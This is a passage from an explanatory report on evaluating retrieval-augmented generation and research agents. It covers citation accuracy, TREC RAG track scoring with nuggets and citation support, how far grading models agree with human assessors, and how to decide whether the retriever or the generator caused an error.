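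The adjacent citation supported 30 to 46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% were supported only by uncited pages. At least 15 to 20% had no support in anything the search returned. These claims were the least accurate, with an average factuality score of 2.84, compared with 3.47 for ChatGPT claims that the adjacent citation supported. Invented links were rare, at 1 to 2% of citations.

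Amani and colleagues are concerned that assistants use sources without crediting them. They may be right, but finding support for a claim in an uncited page doesn't prove that the assistant used that page. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per prompt, and a claim the model learned in training could easily appear in one of them. The platforms are also hard to compare, because a model from each platform's own company graded its replies.

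Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, usually cite working links to relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on questions from DeepResearch Bench and one other set. For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 76.8%, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. All of these models now have successors.

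Other figures are higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracies on DeepResearch Bench of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. It also quotes a score of 65% for citation quality, the best in a test on requests from real users of the search company Perplexity. The studies tested different models, but their counting methods probably matter as much. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model that meant to cite only the last sentence loses marks for the others. They also judge each cited page separately, so a sentence that draws on two pages can fail against each page.

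The second rule makes their most striking result, that citations got worse as agents searched more, harder to interpret. With a limit of two tool calls, such as web searches, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations supported their claims. With ten it was 46%, and with 150 it was 17%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which fits GPT-5.4's steep early fall. The scoring method may also lower the scores, because agents that read more pages write more sentences that combine them, and the method marks those sentences down. Judging the cited pages jointly, as ALCE does, would show how much of the fall comes from worse citations.

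## How does a shared public evaluation put the measures together?

Published citation scores disagree partly because each study picks its own questions and its own way of counting. A shared evaluation removes that cause by having many teams run their systems on the same questions and documents, with one body grading all the output. The most thorough example for retrieval-augmented systems comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of such evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its Retrieval-Augmented Generation track began in 2024, and *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition.

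### Three tasks on one collection

The 2025 systems searched MS MARCO V2.1, a collection of about 11 million web pages. The organisers had split the pages into 113.5 million passages of ten sentences (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). Each passage starts five sentences after the one before, so most sentences appear in two passages.

Each of the 105 questions is a two- or three-sentence description, which TREC calls a narrative. In one, the user wants to know how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of sports. An automated process wrote the narratives by merging groups of related searches, such as "Are professional athletes overpaid?" They read more like research briefs than typical searches.

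Teams could enter any of three main tasks:

- Retrieval: return a ranked list of 100 passages for each question.
- Generation from a fixed list, which TREC calls augmented generation: write an answer from passages that the organisers supply, up to 100 per question.
- The full pipeline: find the passages and write the answer.

In an experimental fourth task, teams were to grade passages automatically. In both answer tasks, the system had to write at most 400 words, sentence by sentence, and attach citations to the sentences. Under the TREC RAG Track (2025) guidelines, the strongest citation should come first.

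To build the fixed list, the organisers merged the top 1,000 results of a sparse and a dense retriever, then reranked the merged list twice to cut it to 100. Their own retrieval run, which used the same final reranker, came seventh of 46, so teams that used the list started from good passages.

Giving every system the same 100 passages mostly isolates the generator, because differences between their answers can't come from the search. The 25 runs that used these passages still varied widely. When a grading model checked the answers against a human-edited list of important facts, the best run included 48% of the facts and the worst 12%. Some of this variation may come from reranking, since a team could reorder the passages and give its generator only some of them. Run names such as "Rerank-Top50" suggest that some teams did.

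Several teams also seem to have entered runs that use the same generator with the fixed list and with their own retrieval. The table gives the share of important facts that their answers included. The pairings are inferred from run names, so the systems may differ in other ways.

| Team and generator | Fixed list | Own retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| UTokyo, GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.49 and 0.47 |
| cfdalab, a GPT model | 0.38 | 0.37 |
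| cfdalab, a Llama model | 0.33 | 0.27 |

UTokyo had the year's best retrieval run, but its answers were no better with those passages than with the organisers' fixed list. cfdalab's best retrieval run scored well below that list, and the weaker passages seem to have hurt the Llama model's answers more than the GPT model's. These are a handful of runs on 22 questions, but they fit the earlier finding that gains in retrieval scores don't always bring matching gains in answer quality.

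### Grading a passage by the parts it answers

A passage rarely answers a whole narrative, so language models split each narrative into at most ten parts, and people review the split and correct it where necessary. The sports narrative has nine parts, including "Athlete compensation issues" and "Innovations in athlete training". An assessor then grades each passage by how many parts it answers.

| Grade | Meaning |
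|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the narrative |
| 1 | On the subject, but answers no part |
| 2 | Answers one part |
| 3 | Answers two or three parts |
| 4 | Answers four or more parts |

These grades serve as the relevance values in nDCG.

The scale rewards breadth, so a passage that covers athletes' pay exhaustively gets a 2, while a survey that covers four parts of the question adequately gets a 4. It also grades each passage separately, which matters for questions that need several passages. The Alder and Birch question has four parts: how much Alder cut, how much Birch cut, which company cut more, and how Birch paid. P1, P2, P4 and P5 each answer one part and get a 2, and P3, on Birch's sales, gets a 1. If the retriever had returned P5 instead of the mistaken news item P2, the grades and the nDCG would be the same, although the context would support the entire gold answer.

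### Nuggets

The answers need a different check, because a narrative has no single gold answer. TREC uses nugget evaluation, a method from its 2003 question-answering track. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and how it was automated. A nugget is a fact that an assessor can mark as present or absent in an answer, whatever the wording. A good answer must contain the vital nuggets, while okay nuggets are worth having but not essential.

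In 2003 the assessors wrote the nuggets themselves after reading the relevant documents. A program called AutoNuggetizer now writes the first draft. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o read the passages graded at least 1 and kept updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each of at most 12 words. In 2025, several models drafted lists independently and GPT-4.1 merged them. For the most careful grading, NIST's assessors then edited the result. They reworded nuggets, split complicated ones, changed their importance, and matched each nugget to a part of the narrative.

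The last step is to compare each answer with the list. The assessor, or a grading model, marks every nugget as fully supported, partially supported or not supported by the answer. The main score ignores partial support and okay nuggets:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets the answer fully supports / all vital nuggets

A second score is the share of the narrative's parts that the answer covers. A part counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate the marking with five nuggets for the sports narrative:

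| Nugget | Importance | Part of the narrative | Support in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is very unequal and controversial | Vital | Athlete compensation | Full |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Vital | Cultural influence | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Business influences | Partial |
| Sports foster social cohesion | Okay | Societal impact | Full |
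| Major leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Okay | Business influences | None |

On these five alone, strict vital recall is 1/3, and the answer covers two of the four parts. Coverage will usually be higher because one nugget is enough to cover a part.

Strict vital recall is close to the claim recall used for short answers. If the four gold claims in the Alder and Birch example were the vital nuggets, the system's answer would score 2/4, and its two false claims would not lower the score. False claims can also become nuggets, because nuggets come from passages that somebody judged relevant. P2 is relevant, so unless an assessor noticed the conflict, "Alder cut its debt by $70m" could become a nugget, and the answer would earn credit for that mistake.

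### Checking each sentence against its citation

Nuggets don't test the citations, so NIST's assessors also read each sentence of an answer next to the first passage it cites. They give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. The two scores are:

- weighted precision = sum of the weights / number of sentences that have a citation
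- weighted recall = sum of the weights / number of sentences

In the track's example, an answer has three sentences. The first sentence's cited passage partially supports it, the second's fully supports it, and the third sentence has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. When every sentence has a citation, the two scores are equal.

The Alder and Birch answer, cited as in the previous section, shows how this differs from an all-or-nothing rule. P2 fully supports a1, and P4 fully supports a4. P4 only partially supports a2 because it mentions Birch's debt cut without the amount. The first passage cited for a3 doesn't support the comparison. With half credit for a2, precision and recall are both 2.5/4 = 0.63, while the ALCE benchmark's citation recall was 0.5. If a3 had no citation, it would still count against recall, but precision would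 rise to 2.5/3 = 0.83.

An assessor reads only one citation per sentence because reading them all would cost too much. In 2024 a sentence could cite up to 20 passages. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues chose to cover more questions rather than more citations per sentence, and human assessors still made almost 11,000 judgements for 36 questions and 45 runs.

Judging only the first citation has side effects. Precision should penalise overcitation, but useless second and third citations can't lower it. A sentence that needs two passages also loses marks. "Birch cut its debt by $50m, more than Alder's $30m", with citations to P5 and P1, would get 0.5 because P5 alone supports only half of it. ALCE joins the cited passages and would give it full marks.

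An answer can also get a high support score from sentences that say little. One sentence that Upadhyay and colleagues list as fully supported nearly restates the question, saying that the impact of sport on society has many facets, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business.

### What the 2025 systems scored

NIST received 46 retrieval runs from 12 groups, 25 fixed-list runs from 9 groups and 51 full-pipeline runs from 16 groups. A run is one system's output for all the questions. People graded retrieval and answers for 22 of the 105 questions, and citations for 17.

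The best retrieval run had an nDCG@30 of 0.69, compared with 0.35 for plain keyword search (BM25). No run's top 100 included more than 24% of the known relevant passages, probably because a broad question has many relevant passages in a web collection.

People graded the answers from 20 runs most thoroughly, editing the nuggets and comparing every answer with them. Among these runs, one from RMIT University had the highest strict vital recall, 0.39, which means it left out or only partly stated about three fifths of the facts that the assessors considered essential. Its answers covered 70% of the narratives' parts. It may not have been the year's best system, because three runs scored higher when a grading model compared every run with the edited nuggets, and two of those were not among the 20.

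The next table shows the human-assessed nugget and citation scores of six runs. Each run's weighted precision equals its weighted recall.

| Run | Task | Strict vital recall | Parts covered | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third (RMIT) | Full pipeline | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | Full pipeline | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | Fixed list | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
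| uema2lab_base | Full pipeline | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | Fixed list | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | Fixed list | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The run with the best citation scores included the fewest important facts in its answers. Its name suggests that it didn't use a language model. It presumably copied sentences from the passages, which inflates citation scores here as it does on ALCE. The run uema2lab_base included a fair number of facts but cited almost none of them correctly.

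The passages may support more of what RMIT's system wrote than its citation score of 0.36 suggests, because some of the sentences that lost credit may rest on a second citation or on two passages together. The rule probably lowers scores most for answers that combine the most material, which would explain part of the trade-off in the table.

### What the scores leave out

None of the scores measures whether a statement is true or whether the generator used the passages it cites. Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge that models have probably seen this web collection in training.

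An abstention scores 0, as it does under plain accuracy, because it contains no nuggets. The 400-word limit keeps systems from collecting nuggets by writing at great length, but it also makes the 2025 results weak evidence of how well systems write the long reports that research agents now produce.

NIST's *2025 RAG Search Track* (2025) provides the questions, their parts, the relevance judgements and the nuggets, so developers can test new systems on them. The relevance labels are incomplete because the assessors had time to judge passages from only three runs per group, so a new retriever's scores may be too low.

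### From 2024 to 2026

The track has moved each year towards longer questions and, in 2026, towards longer answers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 301 short searches from Bing | 105 narratives | 119 narratives, 83 words on average |
| Collection | 113.5 million passages | The same | Over 550 million documents |
| Answer limit | 400 words | 400 words | 1,024 words |
| Fixed-list task | 53 runs | 25 runs | Dropped |

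NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 still listed the fixed-list task. The organisers had removed it by the time the track ran, according to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, a participating team's account (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026). Every team now has to find its own evidence, so the official scores no longer compare generators on the same evidence.

A new retrieval score recovers some of that information by measuring how many nuggets the retrieved documents contain, with a weight of 1 for vital nuggets and 0.5 for okay ones. The documents that Irankhah and colleagues retrieved scored 91% on 25 questions with nuggets written by assessors. Their answers to the same number of questions contained 46% of the vital nuggets. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come after retrieval, and the team blames the way its system turned facts into text. The two figures aren't exactly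 comparable, since the generator read the top 40 documents from an earlier version of the list.

The citation rules also changed, and a sentence may now have at most three citations. Irankhah and colleagues tested their system with formulas that count all of them. Precision averages the weights over every citation, and recall averages them over each sentence's citations. Deleting the citations that a grading model rejected raised precision from 0.73 to 0.93 and left recall at 0.73, but 24% of the sentences in the submitted answers then had no citation.

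*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the official answer scores for the whole track, which came in two batches. A grading model decided which checklist items each answer fully supported, and only the checklist differed between batches. The table gives strict vital recall.

| Checklist | Questions | Best run | Median run | Lowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric written by people | 17 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
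| Nuggets written by assessors | 25 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Nuggets generated automatically | 25 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The rise from 0.39 in 2025 to 0.73 or 0.89 doesn't measure progress, because the questions, the collection and the grader all changed, and the answers could be two and a half times as long. Longer answers tended to contain more of the listed items, especially the automatically generated nuggets, but this may be only because the stronger systems wrote more.

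With the fixed list gone, Zendel and colleagues ran a similar test themselves. They gave the evidence that their strongest type of system had collected to a weaker generator, Qwen3-Next-80B. A grading model gave its reports 1.27 out of 3, compared with 1.87 to 2.33 for their systems built on GPT-5.6 models. Good evidence did not make up for the weaker generator, though the test used only 15 questions.

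The 2026 assessors also read pairs of whole answers side by side and chose the better one, a preference the earlier scores did not capture. The organisers turned these choices into ratings, much as in chess. RMIT entered two systems, one built on the open model GLM-5 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first batch, the Sol system included more of the vital items, 89% against 85%, but the assessors preferred the GLM-5 system on 13 of 17 questions. On a question about school safety, the GLM-5 answer contained a quarter of the vital items but won 13 of its 14 comparisons.

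Zendel and colleagues suspected that readability was the reason. The GLM-5 reports were shorter on most questions and had simpler sentences on all of them, but the gap in readability did not predict how strongly the assessors preferred them. The preference reversed in the second batch, though not by a statistically reliable margin. The assessors for that batch had written nuggets from the documents before comparing any answers. Having just listed the important facts, they may have been quicker to notice which were missing, but the questions had also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

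## How far can the grading model be trusted?

Many of the faithfulness and correctness scores reported so far come from grading models. To check such a model, testers have people grade some of the same answers and compare the verdicts. The statistic they choose strongly affects how good the model looks.

### Agreement on single verdicts

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which the model and the person give the same verdict. It can make the model look more reliable than it is when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a grading model check the same 100 claims, and each marks five as unsupported, with no claim marked unsupported by both. Raw agreement is 90%, although the model missed every claim that the person rejected.

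Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each verdict. In the example it is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, has the same form but estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives 0.89 for the same verdicts.

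Something similar happened in the validation study for *ragR*. Two annotators independently checked 383 statements from answers about three documents, and a grader that follows the Ragas method checked the same statements. The grader's figures are averaged over the two annotators.

| Document | Agreement between people | Kappa between people | Agreement, grader and people | Kappa, grader and people | AC1, grader and people |
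|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 95% | 0.60 | 90% | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Policy brief on social media | 95% | 0.62 | 93% | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 96% | 0.75 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The researchers attribute the low kappas to the shortage of unsupported statements and call the agreement very strong. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the two annotators judged the same statements and still reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other. They often marked the same statements as unsupported, which the grader seldom did. A faithfulness grader is meant to find unsupported statements, so kappa is the more useful coefficient here. The grader did better at judging whether a retrieved passage was useful, where both verdicts were common. Its kappa with the annotators was 0.59 to 0.72, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 between the annotators.

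Sometimes human scores are too uniform to check a grading model against. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the question-answering system of the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators scored 100 answers from 1 to 5, and their faithfulness scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so the annotators agreed about as much as chance would predict. But their average score was 4.78, close to the maximum, which left little variation in the scores. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low alpha to this ceiling, not to real disagreement.

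That is only partly right. Annotators who agreed perfectly would have an alpha of 1 as long as one answer scored differently from the rest, so an alpha of 0.01 means that different annotators gave their few lower scores to different answers. Such ratings can't show whether a grading model recognises an unfaithful answer. Yet the grading model's faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the annotators' average, which is surprising when the annotators barely agreed with each other. On answer relevance, where the scores varied more, alpha was 0.50 and the correlation was 0.78.

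Agreement also falls as the verdicts become finer. In his pilot on partly covered questions, Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the grader agreed with him on 28 (kappa 0.89). He then added a verdict for correct answers with an unsupported claim attached. On 30 new parts, they agreed on only 18 (kappa 0.45). After reviewing the 12 disagreements, he judged that five were his own mistakes, three were the grader's, and four could have gone either way. In a third round with clearer rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with him on 20 of 30 parts and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22.

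In the LASAGNA study, Levy and colleagues had two annotators check the Ragas faithfulness scores, and they also compared grading models. Claude Opus 4.7 regraded 220 answers using the same instructions as GPT-5.1. The kappa between the two models was 0.35 and the correlation between their scores was 0.44, so two strong models with the same instructions can disagree a lot about what counts as faithful. Even agreement between models would be weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share mistakes.

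### Why the ranking of systems can still be right

A grading model that is often wrong about single items can still rank systems correctly, as the 2025 TREC results show. In the passage-grading task, the best automatic graders matched the human assessors' relevance grades in only 30 to 34% of cases. The top run had 34% agreement and a kappa of 0.21. Another run had 32% agreement and a kappa of 0.00, which a grader could get by giving every passage the same grade.

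Upadhyay and colleagues also scored the retrieval runs with grades from an ensemble of five models. Grades that appear to come from this ensemble matched the human assessors' grades only 27% of the time. Even so, the same retrieval run came first under both sets of grades, with an nDCG@30 of 0.68 on the automatic grades and 0.69 on the human ones. Plain keyword search scored 0.33 and 0.35.

Part of the reason is that a grade of 2 instead of 3 hardly changes nDCG, and that random errors cancel out over many passages and questions. A grader that is consistently too generous also does little harm, because every system benefits. To see why, call the share of good answers that the grader passes its sensitivity, and the share of bad answers that it fails its specificity. If t is the true share of good answers, then:

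observed pass rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so its pass rate is 0.20 + 0.70t, where t is the fraction of answers that are good. A system with 86% good answers gets a pass rate of 80%, and a system with 76% gets 73%. The grader ranks the two systems correctly, but it shrinks the gap between them from ten points to seven and misgrades more than one answer in ten.

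The TREC nugget scores fit this pattern. The assessors and GPT-4.1 both checked the answers from 20 runs against the same human-edited lists of facts. GPT-4.1 gave every run a higher strict vital recall than the assessors did, by about nine points on average. But the two rankings, based on the rounded published scores, put only 14 of the 190 pairs of runs in opposite order, and Kendall's τ is about 0.84.

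The next table shows the strict vital recall of the two runs that the assessors scored highest. More of the work is automated in each row than in the one above.

| Who did the grading | Kun-Third (RMIT) | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors edited the nuggets and matched them to the answers | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Assessors edited the nuggets, a model matched them | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Models wrote and matched the nuggets, using passages that assessors had judged | 0.49 | 0.53 |
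| Models did everything, including judging the passages | 0.43 | 0.41 |

For RMIT's run, the fully automatic score of 0.43 is the closest to the human score of 0.39, but this looks like a coincidence, because automatic matching raised the score and drawing the nuggets from passages that models had judged relevant lowered it again. The two runs also swap ranks twice, which matters little because the assessors scored them only two points apart on 22 questions.

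Human and automatic scores differ more on single questions than on whole runs. A developer can therefore use a grading model to choose between two clearly different systems, but the model is poor at identifying which questions a system got wrong or deciding which replies a live system may show.

Hussain and Nielbo report that their annotators and their grading model ranked five retrieval methods consistently, and that a second grading model gave the same ranking as the first. But the annotators graded only 20 answers per method, and the ranking was easy for the two models to produce because much of it depended on how often the encyclopedia's system declined to answer. The system declines when the retriever finds nothing, and the study gives those questions the lowest possible score. This happened for 14% of real users' questions with the best method and 37% with the worst. On the questions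 that the system did answer, the five methods were within 0.12 points of each other on the five-point scale.

### When the grader's errors differ between systems

The ranking is reliable only if the grader makes errors at similar rates on every system. Otherwise, the gap between two systems can depend on which model grades them, as it did in Mohammadi's pilot. He had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade its own replies and those of Llama 3.1 8B, all written without an instruction to stay within the material. Haiku's grades showed that it had handled 54% of the question parts properly and Llama 44%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same replies, the figures were 30% for Haiku and 32% for Llama, a difference too small to tell the models apart.

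With Sonnet as the grader, the rate of unsupported additions to otherwise correct answers rose from 25% to 56% for Haiku's replies and from 26% to 41% for Llama's, counting only the parts that the material covered. The larger rise for Haiku would fit earlier findings that models favour their own text, but the two models also write differently, and the pilot can't separate these explanations. It had only 30 cases, and the original lead was barely statistically reliable.

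GPT-OSS 120B also reversed the order of two runs by a wide margin when it repeated the TREC assessors' citation scoring. The assessors gave a run from the University of Tokyo a weighted recall of 0.54 and a run called hltcoe-gpt5.searcher 0.41, while GPT-OSS gave them 0.60 and 0.68. The model's ranking agreed well with the assessors' over all the runs, so the overall correlation doesn't reveal such a reversal.

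Many studies use the same model to write and grade the answers. Bal and Puhan used GPT-4o-mini for both in their biomedical comparison and acknowledge that this is circular. The *ragR* study did the same, and the LASAGNA study used GPT-5.1 for both until Levy and colleagues tried other graders. A model that misreads a passage while writing may misread it in the same way while grading, and so fail to catch its own mistake. This matters less for Bal and Puhan's comparison because they varied only the retrieval method, so a bias towards GPT-4o-mini's writing would have raised all their scores by similar amounts. It would matter more in a study that compared GPT-4o-mini with another company's generator, or that relied on the faithfulness score of about 0.90 as an absolute figure.

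*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that systems built with knowledge of the grading criteria also score higher. It cites an earlier test in which agreement between automatic and human rankings of retrieval systems, measured by Kendall's τ, fell from 0.89 to 0.63 once the systems included parts of the grader.

### Correcting the score

If a tester knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the observed pass rate can be solved for the true rate:

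true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the observed pass rate is 80% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. The true rate is higher than the observed rate because the grader failed more good answers than it passed bad ones.

The result is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. The true rate would be 92% if the sensitivity were 85%, and 80% if it were 95%. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points requires human verdicts on about 140 good answers.

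Error rates measured on one subject may not hold for another. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe how their consulting firm decides whether a new version of a client's system is fit for release. They tested two grading models on the same 1,200 answers from 12 public datasets and reported the AUROC, the chance that a grader scores a random supported answer above a random unsupported one, which is 0.50 for random guessing. GPT-4.1 nano got 0.60, but it never returned a malformed score, so nothing in its output would have warned users that it was unreliable. GPT-4o got 0.78 overall, but ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the subject. Both models are old. The reference labels came from other language models, and the makers of those labels had calibrated them against human labels.

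Prediction-powered inference avoids separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The ARES framework, as Zeloni and colleagues summarise it, trains small grading models on synthetic examples and then uses this method to calibrate them against a small set of human labels. In its basic form, the tester has the grader judge a large number of answers, has both people and the grader judge a small random sample from the same system, and adds the average difference found in the sample:

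estimate = grader's pass rate on the large set + (people's pass rate − grader's pass rate on the small sample)

Suppose the grader passes 80% of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, people pass 86 and the grader passes 80. The estimated pass rate, corrected for that difference, is 0.80 + (0.86 − 0.80) = 0.86.

Whether the 1,000 automatic verdicts make the estimate more precise depends on how many mistakes the grader made on the 100 answers that humans also graded, of which it passed 80. If it failed nine good answers and passed three bad ones, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 7.1 points. The 100 human verdicts alone have a margin of 6.8 points, so the automatic ones add nothing. If the grader failed only three good answers and passed one bad one, the margin shrinks to about 4.5 points. Prediction-powered inference removes the grader's bias in both cases, but it saves human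 labour only when the grader is already good.

### Sampling error and the case for automatic grading

Even a perfect grader would leave some uncertainty, because a test contains only some of the questions that users might ask. For a pass rate p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With a pass rate of 80% on 100 questions, it is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/100) = 0.078, or about eight points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The correction for grader errors widens the margin. In the example, it divides the margin by 0.70, which turns eight points into 11.

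Many published differences are smaller than this. In Bal and Puhan's test on 250 questions, the best retrieval method had a combined score of 0.827, and the baseline, plain vector search, scored 0.822. The 95% interval for the best method's contextual precision alone ran from 0.818 to 0.885. Testing both methods on the same questions helps, since a hard question lowers both scores, but a difference of half a point is still too small to justify choosing one method over the other.

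Zeloni and colleagues try to account for this uncertainty when deciding whether to release a new version. They estimate the probability that its true pass rate is more than three points below the old version's. They block the release if that probability reaches 80%, and send it to a person for review if it reaches 50%. In simulations where the new version really was worse, it was still released in 22 to 35% of cases under their stricter settings, compared with 29 to 42% under a simpler rule.

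Sampling error is also the best argument for automatic grading, because human verdicts are scarce. Even at TREC 2025 they covered only about a fifth of the questions. Automatic verdicts are cheap enough to collect by the thousand. Hussain and Nielbo's model graded 20,000 pairs of question and retrieval method, while their annotators graded 100 answers. Bal and Puhan paid OpenAI about $11 in total, which included writing and grading the answers for six test conditions of 250 questions each.

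A grading model that makes errors can be more likely than error-free human graders to identify the better of two systems, provided that it grades many more answers and makes errors at the same rates on both systems. Suppose the systems' true pass rates are 86% and 81%, and they are tested on separate sets of questions. If people grade 100 answers from each without error, the expected five-point gap is about the size of its standard error, so the test could easily show no gap or favor the worse system. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity grades 1,000 answers from each, the expected gap shrinks to 3.5 points but is almost twice its standard error.

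People make mistakes too, as Mohammadi found when he rechecked his own labels. Evaluators still need human verdicts to check whether a grader's error rates are acceptable and whether they are similar across the systems being compared. Before letting a grading model block a release, Zeloni and colleagues ask for at least 100 labelled cases from the client's own subject. Two people label each case independently, and the rarer verdict must make up at least 30% of the cases, which avoids the imbalance that lowered kappa in the *ragR* study. Zeloni's team repeats the check whenever the grading model changes, since companies can update a hosted model without notice.

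## Was the retriever or the generator at fault?

After a grader marks an answer wrong, a developer has to decide whether to fix the retriever or the generator. The simplest rule uses the sufficient-context label, which shows whether the context held enough information for a definite answer. Under this rule, the retriever is at fault if the context was insufficient, and the generator is at fault otherwise.

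*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a version that needs only two scores, context recall and faithfulness. Low context recall means a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness. Adequate context recall with low faithfulness means a generation failure. If both scores are adequate and the answer is still marked wrong, a person should check the gold answer and the grading model. On 600 simulated wrong answers, each with one planted cause, the rule assigned 306 to retrieval, assigned 260 to generation, and left 34 undecided. It agreed with the planted cause 91% of the time. Real errors are probably harder to sort because they can have several causes.

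### Simple rules applied to the example

The retriever missed P5, so the context for the Alder and Birch question was insufficient, and under the rule the retriever is at fault. But even with P5 in the context, the generator would most likely still have compared $70m with $50m and named Alder. It gave Birch's $50m correctly without P5, and both wrong claims come from the $70m for Alder, which it took from the news item (P2) instead of the annual report (P1).

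The two-score rule would also give the wrong diagnosis after the repair. With all five passages, context recall is 4/4. Faithfulness is also 4/4 if the grader accepts any support, because P2 supports a1, P5 supports a2, P2 and P5 together support a3, and P4 supports a4. Someone would then have to check the gold answer and the grading model, though neither is at fault. A strict sufficiency grader might instead call the context insufficient because P1 and P2 conflict, and the retriever would be blamed even though it returned every gold passage.

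Other papers assign fault by different rules and so reach different verdicts. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counts a retrieval failure only if no returned passage comes from the gold source. Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, first check whether the passages support the answer. If not, the answer counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct, because a lawyer can't verify it. A supported but wrong answer counts as a retrieval error if the retriever missed the gold passage, and as a reasoning error if the retriever found it.

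| Rule | What decides the Alder and Birch case | At fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | P5 is missing | Retriever |
| Any gold passage is enough | P1 and P4 are present | Generator |
| Butler and Butler's order | No passage supports a2 or a3 | Generator |

The second rule is especially likely to miss retriever failures on questions that need several passages. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested questions that draw on two to four facts from news articles. Their retriever found at least one relevant passage far more often than it found all of them, so a tester who requires only one would blame the generator for many retrieval failures.

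### Tracing each claim to a source

Ru and colleagues avoid giving one verdict per answer. Their framework, RAGChecker, checks the claims in the answer and the gold answer against each other and against every retrieved passage. A passage counts as relevant if it entails at least one gold claim. The retriever gets two scores: context recall, which they call claim recall, and context precision, here the share of returned passages that are relevant. The generator gets a faithfulness score and five more ratios:

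- context utilization = gold claims found in both the context and the answer / gold claims found in the context
- relevant noise sensitivity = wrong claims that a relevant passage supports / all claims in the answer
- irrelevant noise sensitivity = wrong claims that an irrelevant passage supports / all claims in the answer
- hallucination = wrong claims that no passage supports / all claims in the answer
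- self-knowledge = correct claims that no passage supports / all claims in the answer

In the example, P1 and P4 are relevant because they entail g1 and g4, while P2 and P3 entail no gold claim.

| Measure | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Context recall | g1 and g4, out of four gold claims | 2/4 |
| Context precision | P1 and P4, out of four passages | 2/4 |
| Faithfulness | a1 and a4 | 2/4 |
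| Context utilization | g4, out of g1 and g4 | 1/2 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | None | 0/4 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | a1, from P2 | 1/4 |
| Hallucination | a3 | 1/4 |
| Self-knowledge | a2 | 1/4 |

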